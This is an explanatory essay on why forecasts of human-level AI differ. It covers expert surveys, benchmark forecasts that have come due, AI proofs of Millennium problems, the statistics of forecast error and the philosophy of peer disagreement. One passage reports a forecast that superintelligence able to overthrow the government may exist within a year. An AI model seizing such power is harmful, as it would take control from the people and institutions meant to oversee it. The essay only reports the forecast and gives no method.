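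METR's finding at Anthropic points the other way, because METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up there. Steady growth may still have been essential, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic could have done the same without new chips.

The argument about data depends on the kind of task. A model can practise mathematics or programming on problems that a computer checks automatically, so it doesn't need an endless supply of human examples, but a computer can't check a hospital's five-year strategy that way. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so, as Lorica notes, it is unclear how far the results apply to messier work. AI could master AI research long before management if that research is mostly checkable, but METR's measurements may be too encouraging if the important research decisions are hard to check.

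### Physical work and the last few jobs

Although HLMI and FAOL both include physical work, ESPAI respondents in 2023 saw intellectual work as a bigger reason to expect a late date. They gave all but six of the survey's 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Only one of those six was physical, installing the wiring in a new house. The others included writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents expected robots to fold laundry and assemble LEGO sets sooner.

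Many of the jobs that people named as likely to be among the last automated were outside manual work. After computing and science, the most common categories were healthcare, management and the arts. Healthcare, though, combines physical skill with judgment, and a robot surgeon has much less room for error than a robot that folds shirts.

The word "all" delays FAOL further. Imagine twenty especially difficult jobs, each with a 90% chance of being automatable by 2050. If each depends on a separate breakthrough, the chance that all twenty are automatable by then is

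0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

But if a single system learns new jobs as easily as a capable person does, it will mostly succeed or fail at all of them together, and the chance that it succeeds at all of them could be close to 90%. So someone who pictures a long list of separate engineering projects will give a much later date than someone who pictures one general worker, even if they agree about every job on the list.

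The two sides can also agree about robots in the short term. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently thinks a lot of difficult work will remain after robots can do these jobs.

### Named forecasts in late 2026

The people whose forecasts made news in November 2026 were often forecasting different events. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains about this in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), where he distinguishes when a capable system exists from when it affects the physical world and when people can no longer change course. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, focuses on loss of control. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one in three chance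 that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, unless companies slow down.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones alone | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
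| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP's median expert | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

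Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Erdil's date of 2040 is 13 years later than the AI Futures Project's 2027, but his is for all work and theirs is for AI research. Erdil and Kokotajlo are much closer when they forecast the same event, and both thought even Erdil's 20% estimate was high enough to require a serious plan. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project are closer still, since he puts the chance not far below 50%.

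These forecasters also change their minds. Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel's older interview with Erdil begins under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". If Erdil had the same milestone in mind then, he has since moved his date more than ten years earlier. LEAP's experts gave their forecast in spring, months before the METR report, and might answer differently now.

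Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes the premise that human work will end when a laboratory passes some milestone. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, he compares AI to electricity, which took a long time to move from invention to useful products and then to widespread use. He calls AI a "normal technology", meaning that it could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but through the same slow stages. He takes seriously the possibility that recursive self-improvement could break this pattern.

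Narayanan's argument doesn't imply an answer to ESPAI's question, which is when machines *could* do all the work, whether or not anyone uses them. He could accept an early date for HLMI and still expect most people to have jobs long afterwards. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams distinguishes the claims that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Erdil mainly doubts the step from automated research to superintelligence, and Narayanan mainly doubts the step from what AI can do in the laboratory to its effects on the world.

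Some senior researchers have said "never". Oren Etzioni asked AAAI fellows in 2016 when superintelligence would arrive. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 25% chose "never", 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and nobody chose the next ten years. People may answer "never" because they think machines can't do some kinds of human work, that machines will never do all of it more cheaply, or that governments will stop the research first. The last reason shouldn't affect answers to ESPAI's HLMI question, which assumes no major disruption to science. The poll is ten years old, and some of the fellows may have changed their minds.

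### Which disputes evidence could settle

A 2025 pilot study shows that one result could bring forecasters much closer together. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, with two years bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in *effective compute*, which accounts for both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. For example, if a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much to do the same job, effective compute has grown fourfold.

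| Median chance of threefold acceleration before 2029 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduces the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecasts. They seem to have doubted that AI would get that good at research more than they doubted what would follow if it did.

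Participants' written reasons show why an easier test would not have the same effect. Both groups said they would learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. One participant thought "superhuman coding" was more or less already expected. Another compared training on such tasks to teaching to the test, which can raise scores without broadening a student's skills. A third doubted that the benchmark measured novelty and open-ended planning, which this participant thought mattered a lot for speeding up research.

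The study is small, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile. The eight experts also don't represent AI researchers in general, since METR chose them for experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

A second measurement of the pace of progress at Anthropic could be even more useful than month-long projects. If the feedback loop is strong, progress should speed up from twice its earlier pace to three or four times that pace, but if AI tools have given a one-off boost, it should level off. METR could test this within a year or two, preferably at several companies and with fewer redactions.

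Seeing whether the AI that Kokotajlo and Erdil describe arrives before 2029 won't come close to settling who is right, because both forecasters left plenty of room for being wrong. Someone who trusts them equally could treat Kokotajlo's forecast for that period as exactly 50% and Erdil's as exactly 20%. If the AI arrives in time, that person should become 71% confident in Kokotajlo's view, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71. If it doesn't, they should become 62% confident in Erdil's, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

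Discussion alone has done little to bring forecasters closer together. Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and debating in four stages at the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. The median date for AGI was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The organisers reported that beliefs converged very little, and the widest disagreements were about AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

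Events may have shifted forecasts more than argument has. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale, while superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved, from 0.36 points to 0.17. In the same spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', the reverse of the tournament's result. This suggests that superforecasters aren't permanently attached to late dates, although LEAP and the tournament had different participants and questions, so it doesn't prove that any individual forecaster changed their mind.

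The disagreement about what AI will do to the world looks much harder to settle. METR's pilot also covered extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in one year. Superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for every event, while experts' were above 18%. Assuming threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but didn't close the gap. The experts mostly took such acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme events either way. Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic would do little to resolve this disagreement, since the two groups disagree about what faster progress would lead to.

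## Whether disagreement shows how wrong forecasters will be

HLMI can have only one arrival date, so researchers whose forecasts are decades apart can't all be close to it. Simple algebra gives a minimum for the average size of their individual errors, which anyone can calculate before HLMI arrives. The average of their forecasts could still be exactly right. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a group could all give the same date and be wrong by decades.

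### The least they can be wrong by

Suppose n people each give one estimate of the wait. Call the estimates x₁ to xₙ, their average m and the true wait T. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from their own estimate to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T)

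Averaging over all n people removes the last term, because the estimates above the average exactly balance those below it. That leaves

average of (xᵢ − T)² = (m − T)² + average of (xᵢ − m)²

Forecasters' average squared error equals the squared error of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It resembles the split of a linear pool's variance, except that it includes the actual outcome as well as people's beliefs.

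The three earlier forecasts of 10, 30 and 110 years have an average of 50 and a variance of 1,867. The squared error of the average can't be less than zero, so the average squared individual error is at least 1,867 whatever the true date. That makes the root-mean-square error at least about 43 years.

| True wait | Individual errors | Error of the average | Root-mean-square individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
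| 3 years | 7, 27 and 107 years | 47 years | 64 years |
| 20 years | 10, 10 and 90 years | 30 years | 53 years |
| 50 years | 40, 20 and 60 years | 0 | 43 years |
| 110 years | 100, 80 and 0 years | 60 years | 74 years |

If the true wait is 50 years, all three people are off by at least 20 years, but their average is exactly right. Disagreement therefore can't show that an average is wrong. If the true wait is 20 years, two of the three people are closer than the average, so the average isn't always more accurate than the individual forecasts. Its error is only guaranteed to be smaller than their root-mean-square error.

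Forecasters can agree and still be very wrong. If all three had said 30 years, the minimum error would be zero, but if the true wait were 110 years, each would be off by 80 years.

For the ESPAI answers, the calculation again works better in logarithms. The natural logarithms of respondents' waits until their 50% dates for HLMI have a standard deviation of about 0.95. Their root-mean-square error must be at least that large, which corresponds to getting the wait wrong by a factor of about 2.6.

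Counting respondents gives a similar result without any squaring. At least 15% of them put the 50% point for HLMI within 7 years, and at least 15% put it 50 or more years away. Those dates are at least 43 years apart, so whenever HLMI arrives, at least one group's dates will be off by more than 21 years.

Someone who spreads their probabilities over many years can miss their 50% date by 21 years without having made a bad forecast. But the probabilities for 2043 conflict too. At least 15% of respondents put the chance of HLMI by then at 90% or more, and at least another 15% put it at 10% or less. Whether or not HLMI has arrived by 2043, at least 15% of respondents will have given the actual outcome no more than a 10% chance.

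### Curves that must be too narrow

The identity can also expose overconfidence before the event. If forecasters' curves are the right width, their squared errors should on average equal the variance of their curves. But by the identity, their average squared error can't be less than the variance between forecasters. So if forecasters differ from one another by more than their own curves allow for, their errors will on average be larger than they expect, whatever happens.

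The rough estimates used earlier, which are for logarithms of years, can be applied to the 2023 answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). They put the standard deviation of a typical respondent's own curve at about 0.36 and the standard deviation between respondents at about 1.1. If FAOL ever arrives, the respondents' root-mean-square error will be at least three times as large as their curves imply. The more cautious estimates of individual uncertainty lower that minimum to a little under twice.

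For HLMI the two numbers were about 0.9 and 0.95. The curves could be roughly wide enough only if the group's average turns out to be almost exactly right, because any error in the average adds to the minimum.

### What economists found

The error of the average depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose that each forecaster's error consists of a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and a personal part unrelated to anyone else's. Write s for the expected square of the shared part and v for the variance of the personal part. For n forecasters,

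expected squared error of the average = s + v/n

expected variance between forecasts = v × (n − 1)/n

With 1,714 people, v/n is tiny, so nearly all the error of the average comes from the shared error, s, while all the disagreement comes from personal differences, v. Disagreement can therefore help someone judge the average only if personal differences tend to be large when shared errors are large.

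Economists can check whether disagreement shows how wrong forecasters will be, because similar groups of forecasters predict inflation and growth every quarter and soon learn the results. Since 1968, a survey of professional forecasters in the United States has asked for probabilities as well as single best estimates. For instance, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that inflation will be between 3% and 4%. Researchers can therefore compare the differences between forecasters with the uncertainty each one reports.

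In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987), Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros used surveys from 1968 to 1981 to compare the disagreement between forecasters' best estimates with the uncertainty in their own probabilities. They found that disagreement tended to understate this uncertainty. For inflation, the two tended to rise and fall together, so disagreement was still somewhat useful as a warning sign.

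In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng divided forecast errors into shared and personal parts and showed that total uncertainty is disagreement plus the expected size of the shocks that hit every forecast at once. If ten economists predict inflation of between 2.9% and 3.1% and a war then doubles the price of oil, all ten will be wrong by about the same amount. Lahiri and Sheng tested the idea on the American survey's probability forecasts and found that disagreement is a reasonable guide to uncertainty when the economy is stable and the forecast is for the near future. It is a worse guide in turbulent periods and over longer horizons, which give shared shocks more time to build up.

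More recent evidence is even less favourable. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2021), Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy followed individual forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey of growth, inflation and unemployment forecasts. They found a negligible relationship between how uncertain forecasters were and how much they disagreed, in both calm and volatile periods.

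Disagreement is the least reliable guide to forecast error when the horizon is long and the field changes quickly, and HLMI forecasts meet both conditions, with a horizon of decades. Zarnowitz and Lambros found that disagreement among economists was smaller than the typical forecaster's own uncertainty, but in the AI surveys, disagreement about HLMI is at least as large. Economists start from the same published figures for last quarter, while AI researchers have no agreed figure for how far the field has come, so they can disagree about the starting point as well as the speed of progress.

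### One event and no track record

Economists can estimate the size of forecasters' shared errors from fifty years of past forecasts. HLMI will arrive at most once, so there is no similar record of how far the average forecast missed.

For other kinds of forecasts, a long record can show how accurate forecasters have been. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, so even a record this large provides little evidence about forecasts for the middle of the century.

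The ESPAI answers give one clue to how large shared errors can be. In 2023, the average forecasts for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart. If the two questions describe nearly the same event, at least one of those averages must be wrong by about 35 years or more, however many people contributed to it.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to build a track record from 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the early decades of the field. The predictions differed widely, and more than a third of them put AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and the same as predictions that had already failed. For years people cited the paper as evidence that AI experts have no special knowledge of timelines.

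The finding about experts came from a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public dataset didn't classify people as experts or non-experts. The column used in the paper seemed to record how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of several options. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations, the groups did differ, and people working on artificial general intelligence gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

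The comparison with failed predictions is limited because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A forecast made in 2000 for 2050 could not yet count as a failure. The collection also covers people who chose to publish a date, and they may be more excited about AI than their colleagues. It is still good evidence that confident dates for human-level AI have passed without its arrival, but it can't show how large the error in today's surveys is.

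### AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of smaller milestones can build a track record sooner. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and they expected HLMI much earlier than ESPAI respondents do.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
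| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

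The median forecasts for benchmarks were good. Two were almost exact, and only Cybench was a bad miss. The FrontierMath forecast is slightly less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% while the survey was still open. The forecasts about the wider world were worse. Revenue was nearly double its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. Epoch AI notes that many people extrapolated revenue growth of two to three times a year, when revenue actually grew about 4.8 times a year.

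LEAP's experts made worse forecasts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

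A commenter on the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and luck is more likely to inflate the record because it is the highest of several models' scores. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than the jump in the score. But the LEAP question was about the score, which most experts expected to rise much more slowly.

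LEAP's spring 2026 survey gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for software tasks by the end of the year, and AI nearly reached that level before the survey closed. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and only about 0.1 of a doubling remained with more than seven months to go.

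These errors are mostly underestimates of progress. Todd compared groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18. The Forecasting Research Institute had also found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

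Experts and superforecasters sometimes disagreed a great deal, but both underestimated how fast AI would progress, so any average of their forecasts would also have been too slow. Their answers to many questions also rest on the same few models and trends, so ten underestimates may amount to only two or three independent mistakes.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. AI's progress on the other six is an unusually severe test of forecasts, but the forecasters weren't all answering the same question.

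The first Millennium Prize Problem that AI solved concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations' solutions can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians.

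A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says that independent mathematicians checked the proof's 17 million lines with several programs the next day.

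| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle forecast | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027 | Middle half 3% to 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | The same | 20% by 2030 | Middle half 10% to 50% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | The same | 60% by 2040 | Middle half 30% to 81% |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | December 2035 | Before 2030 to August 2045 |

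The LEAP figures come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and the others come from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. The spread in the last row covers the middle half of the crowd's combined distribution, while LEAP's spread covers the middle half of experts.

The 2023 ESPAI used a stricter milestone than LEAP. Grace and colleagues asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". They told respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In their chart, the average forecast for this milestone reaches 50% probability later than the one for HLMI, as do the forecasts for automating the jobs of surgeons and AI researchers.

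The Riemann proof doesn't meet that description, because it didn't come from giving a machine a list and waiting. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That fits LEAP's "substantially assist" well.

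The Navier–Stokes proof comes much closer. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. The number of agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and they worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof as the product of an internal system.

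How far the mathematicians' direction counts as "more input" is debatable. The influence of earlier human work is also debatable, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on related problems with the help of AI products, including OpenAI's. OpenAI said its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models. The ESPAI milestone arrived more than twenty years before the average forecast's 50% date if we read it fairly generously. It hasn't quite arrived on a strict reading, though it is hard to believe that it is still two decades away.

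LEAP's wording caused other difficulties. Many of the experts who gave low probabilities noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought almost ruled out 2027, so their answers partly reflect the institute's timetable and not only their opinion of AI. Experts also disagreed about how much help counts as substantial. The spread would have been smaller if everyone had imagined the same event.

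Still, people disagreed about AI. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it about twenty months after his statement. Many with low forecasts thought that such problems needed deep new concepts, and some thought that AI would need an entirely new architecture to find them.

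The low forecasters also relied on history. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, and at that rate the chance of another within the 2.3 years from the survey to the end of 2027 is

1 − e^(−0.04 × 2.3) ≈ 9%

At the old rate, the probability of a solution by the end of 2030 is about 19%. The median expert's answers of 10% and 20% nearly match the old-rate figures, as if AI would contribute to the next solution without making it come much sooner. The experts may not have used the old rate to reach these numbers, but any forecast close to it was bound to do badly once AI changed the rate.

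Events with a 10% chance do happen, so a single success can't prove that the median expert was miscalibrated. It does favour the experts who thought success more likely. A tenth of experts gave at least a 44.5% chance by 2027, about fifteen times the 3% at the lower quartile.

The Navier–Stokes proof didn't prepare people for the next solution to a Millennium problem. Williams reports that superforecasters later gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The superforecasters' estimate was far above the historical rate, which implies only about a 1% chance of a solution in any three months, but it was still too low.

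### Was the truth in the middle half?

If forecasters had no errors in common, and the true outcome behaved like one more answer drawn from the same range, it would fall inside the middle half of their answers about half the time. If outcomes fall there much less often, the group is either biased or too much in agreement. Checking this requires quartiles, but reports on forecasts often publish only medians, as Epoch AI's table does. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, so those outcomes probably fell inside the middle half, but the medians aren't enough to tell whether the outcomes for Cybench and revenue, which the forecasts missed, fell outside it.

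Yes-or-no questions need a different approach, since the outcome is always 0% or 100%. LEAP's Millennium forecasts can be turned into dates by taking the year when each expert's probability of a solution reaches 50%. The 90th percentile of answers for 2027 was 44.5%, so no more than a tenth of experts gave a solution by then at least a 50% chance. About a quarter gave 50% or more for 2030, while at least a quarter were still below 50% for 2040. The middle half of the experts' 50% dates therefore ran from about 2030 to some time after 2040.

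AI solved Navier–Stokes in 2026, which was outside the middle half of the experts' forecasts and earlier than at least nine in ten experts thought likely. Even with the two-year wait, the relevant date would be late 2028 at the earliest, still before the middle half begins. The range of forecasts included an early solution, but very few experts expected one.

Some milestones have come earlier than forecast, and others later. Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high mark by 2026, and GPT-4 could do roughly that in 2023. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by the early 2020s, but in late 2026 Erdil was still forecasting this for the end of 2027.

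Other milestones are hard to score. Grace and colleagues asked when AI could "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, including choosing which theorems to prove. The average forecast fell between 2033 and 2047. Williams notes that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. This makes the proving look routine, but it doesn't show that AI chose which theorems to prove.

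Respondents also seem to have shared a mistake about the order of two milestones. In 2023 they expected laundry-folding robots well before AI that could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but the mathematics milestone seems to have come first. A group can make this kind of mistake without it showing in the spread of answers to either question.

People who make good short-range forecasts aren't necessarily right about HLMI. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Someone can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but a late date for HLMI because they doubt that high scores translate into the ability to do most people's jobs. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial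 difference between Lifland and Erdil, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

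## What a reader should believe when experts disagree

Past forecasts don't show which AI researchers to trust about when HLMI will arrive. Its arrival will show whose forecasts were closest, but too late to help readers, who have to decide what to believe while the experts still disagree.

Philosophers have asked what an expert should do when an equally good expert disagrees, and what an outsider who can't judge the subject at all should do when experts disagree. Most readers of a survey are outsiders, but their problem is easier to understand after the experts' problem.

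### Splitting a restaurant bill

You and four friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total equally. You work out the shares in your head and get $43 each. One friend does the same and gets $45. You have both done this many times, and when your answers have differed, each of you has been right equally often. Neither of you is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that you should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

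The friend is your *epistemic peer*, someone as well informed and as competent on the question as you are. Before dinner, you would have said that if the two of you disagreed, either could be wrong. You already knew then that your own calculation would seem convincing to you, so remembering that it looked fine doesn't give you a new reason to favor your answer.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns this into a general rule, the *equal weight view*:

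P(I am right, now that we disagree) = P(I would be right | we disagree in these circumstances)

To find the right-hand side, you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and rely on what else you know about the two of you. For a peer, the figure is 50%. If you know your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and the day is hot, the figure might be 80%.

Elga defends the rule with an example in which two friends judge a long series of close horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident in her own judgment whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that she is the better judge. Yet her only evidence would be a comparison of her friend's answers with her own. Elga thinks it would be absurd for her to draw that conclusion, which she can avoid only by staying at 50%.

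The rule doesn't require you to take every answer seriously. If your friend's answer is $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks you can dismiss it. Comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently hasn't done it. The ESPAI answers in which the probability of arrival fell over time are similar, because anyone can see the mistake without knowing about AI. You can't dismiss a forecast of 2030 or 2150 this way, because showing that it's wrong requires arguing about AI.

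Even if both sides of a dispute are reasonable, they may not be justified in keeping their views. Christensen gives the example of two doctors who have examined the same patient. One gives 65% to the simpler of two diagnoses, and the other gives 65% to the one that fits the data slightly better. Suppose the simpler diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. If the first doctor thinks her colleague's way of weighing the evidence is as good as hers, she can't justify the pain by saying that she happened to arrive at 65%. AI researchers similarly have to choose how much weight to give recent progress and how much to give the field's history of failed predictions.

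### Does everyone have to give up their opinions?

Informed people disagree about most political, moral and scientific controversies, so the equal weight view seems to leave nobody with a firm opinion about any of them. Elga replies that people in such disputes are seldom peers in the sense the view requires. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and what rights are. When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth as likely as she is to be right about abortion. If Ann sets aside the related questions too, she has too little left to form any opinion of Beth's judgment, and the equal weight view doesn't determine what she should believe.

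Some disputes about AI timelines involve several disagreements at once. A researcher who expects high-level machine intelligence by 2030 may also believe that present methods will keep working, that AI will soon automate AI research, and that a shortage of chips won't prevent this. One who expects it after 2100 may reject all three beliefs. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have more in common. Both accept that AI could speed up its own development, but they disagree about how likely this is before 2029, so each has a reason to move towards the other's view.

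Under Elga's rule, people will defer most to those who already agree with them on related matters. Elga accepts this unattractive consequence, but says that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments, and that the rule requires much more deference than most people show.

Wilson argues in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* that under Elga's framework, a person's final opinion can depend on whether they hear a peer's view before or after some other piece of evidence. The order shouldn't matter, because the person ends up with the same information. Averaging probabilities year by year, as the ESPAI team does, has the same flaw.

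### Kelly's objection

Kelly raises a more serious objection to the equal weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, arguing that it disregards the evidence people started with. If two colleagues study the same evidence for a hypothesis, and one gives it a 20% chance and the other 80%, then under the equal weight view both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly finds it implausible that, when the evidence supports 20%, the colleague who read it correctly has to move as far as the one who misread it.

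The equal weight view has a stranger result when peers make similar mistakes. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% probability for a hypothesis, but one peer gives it 70% and the other 90%. They split the difference at 80%. If the equal weight view is correct, 80% is now a reasonable opinion, although each has learned only that the other was also too confident.

A defender of splitting the difference could say that it is necessary for a reasonable opinion but not enough, because the opinion must also start from a sound reading of the evidence. Kelly replies that the two colleagues in the earlier case would then have the same evidence and the same 50% estimate, yet only one of them would be reasonable. A better defense is that neither colleague knows who made the mistake, so advising whoever is right to stand firm doesn't help when both think they are right.

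That is also the main difficulty for Kelly's alternative, the *total evidence view*, according to which a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. Kelly thinks even a mathematician who has found a correct proof should become less confident if several colleagues, consulted separately, all call it unsound. But a proof is very strong evidence, so a single doubter shouldn't reduce her confidence to 50%.

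Kelly answers that people who have shared their reasons can examine each other's, unlike two thermometers that show different temperatures. Someone who has reasoned well usually has some sense of having done so, even if they can't be certain. This argument is convincing for a proof, where a critic can point to the line that fails, but less so for AI timelines, where two people may disagree about how far to trust a trend that has lasted a few years without either being able to point to an error.

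Kelly and the defenders of equal weight largely agree about what someone who has seen none of the original evidence should believe. If an outsider knows only that two equally well-informed people gave probabilities of 20% and 80%, Kelly accepts that 50% is at least as reasonable as any other answer. A reader who knows nothing about AI except the survey results is in roughly this position.

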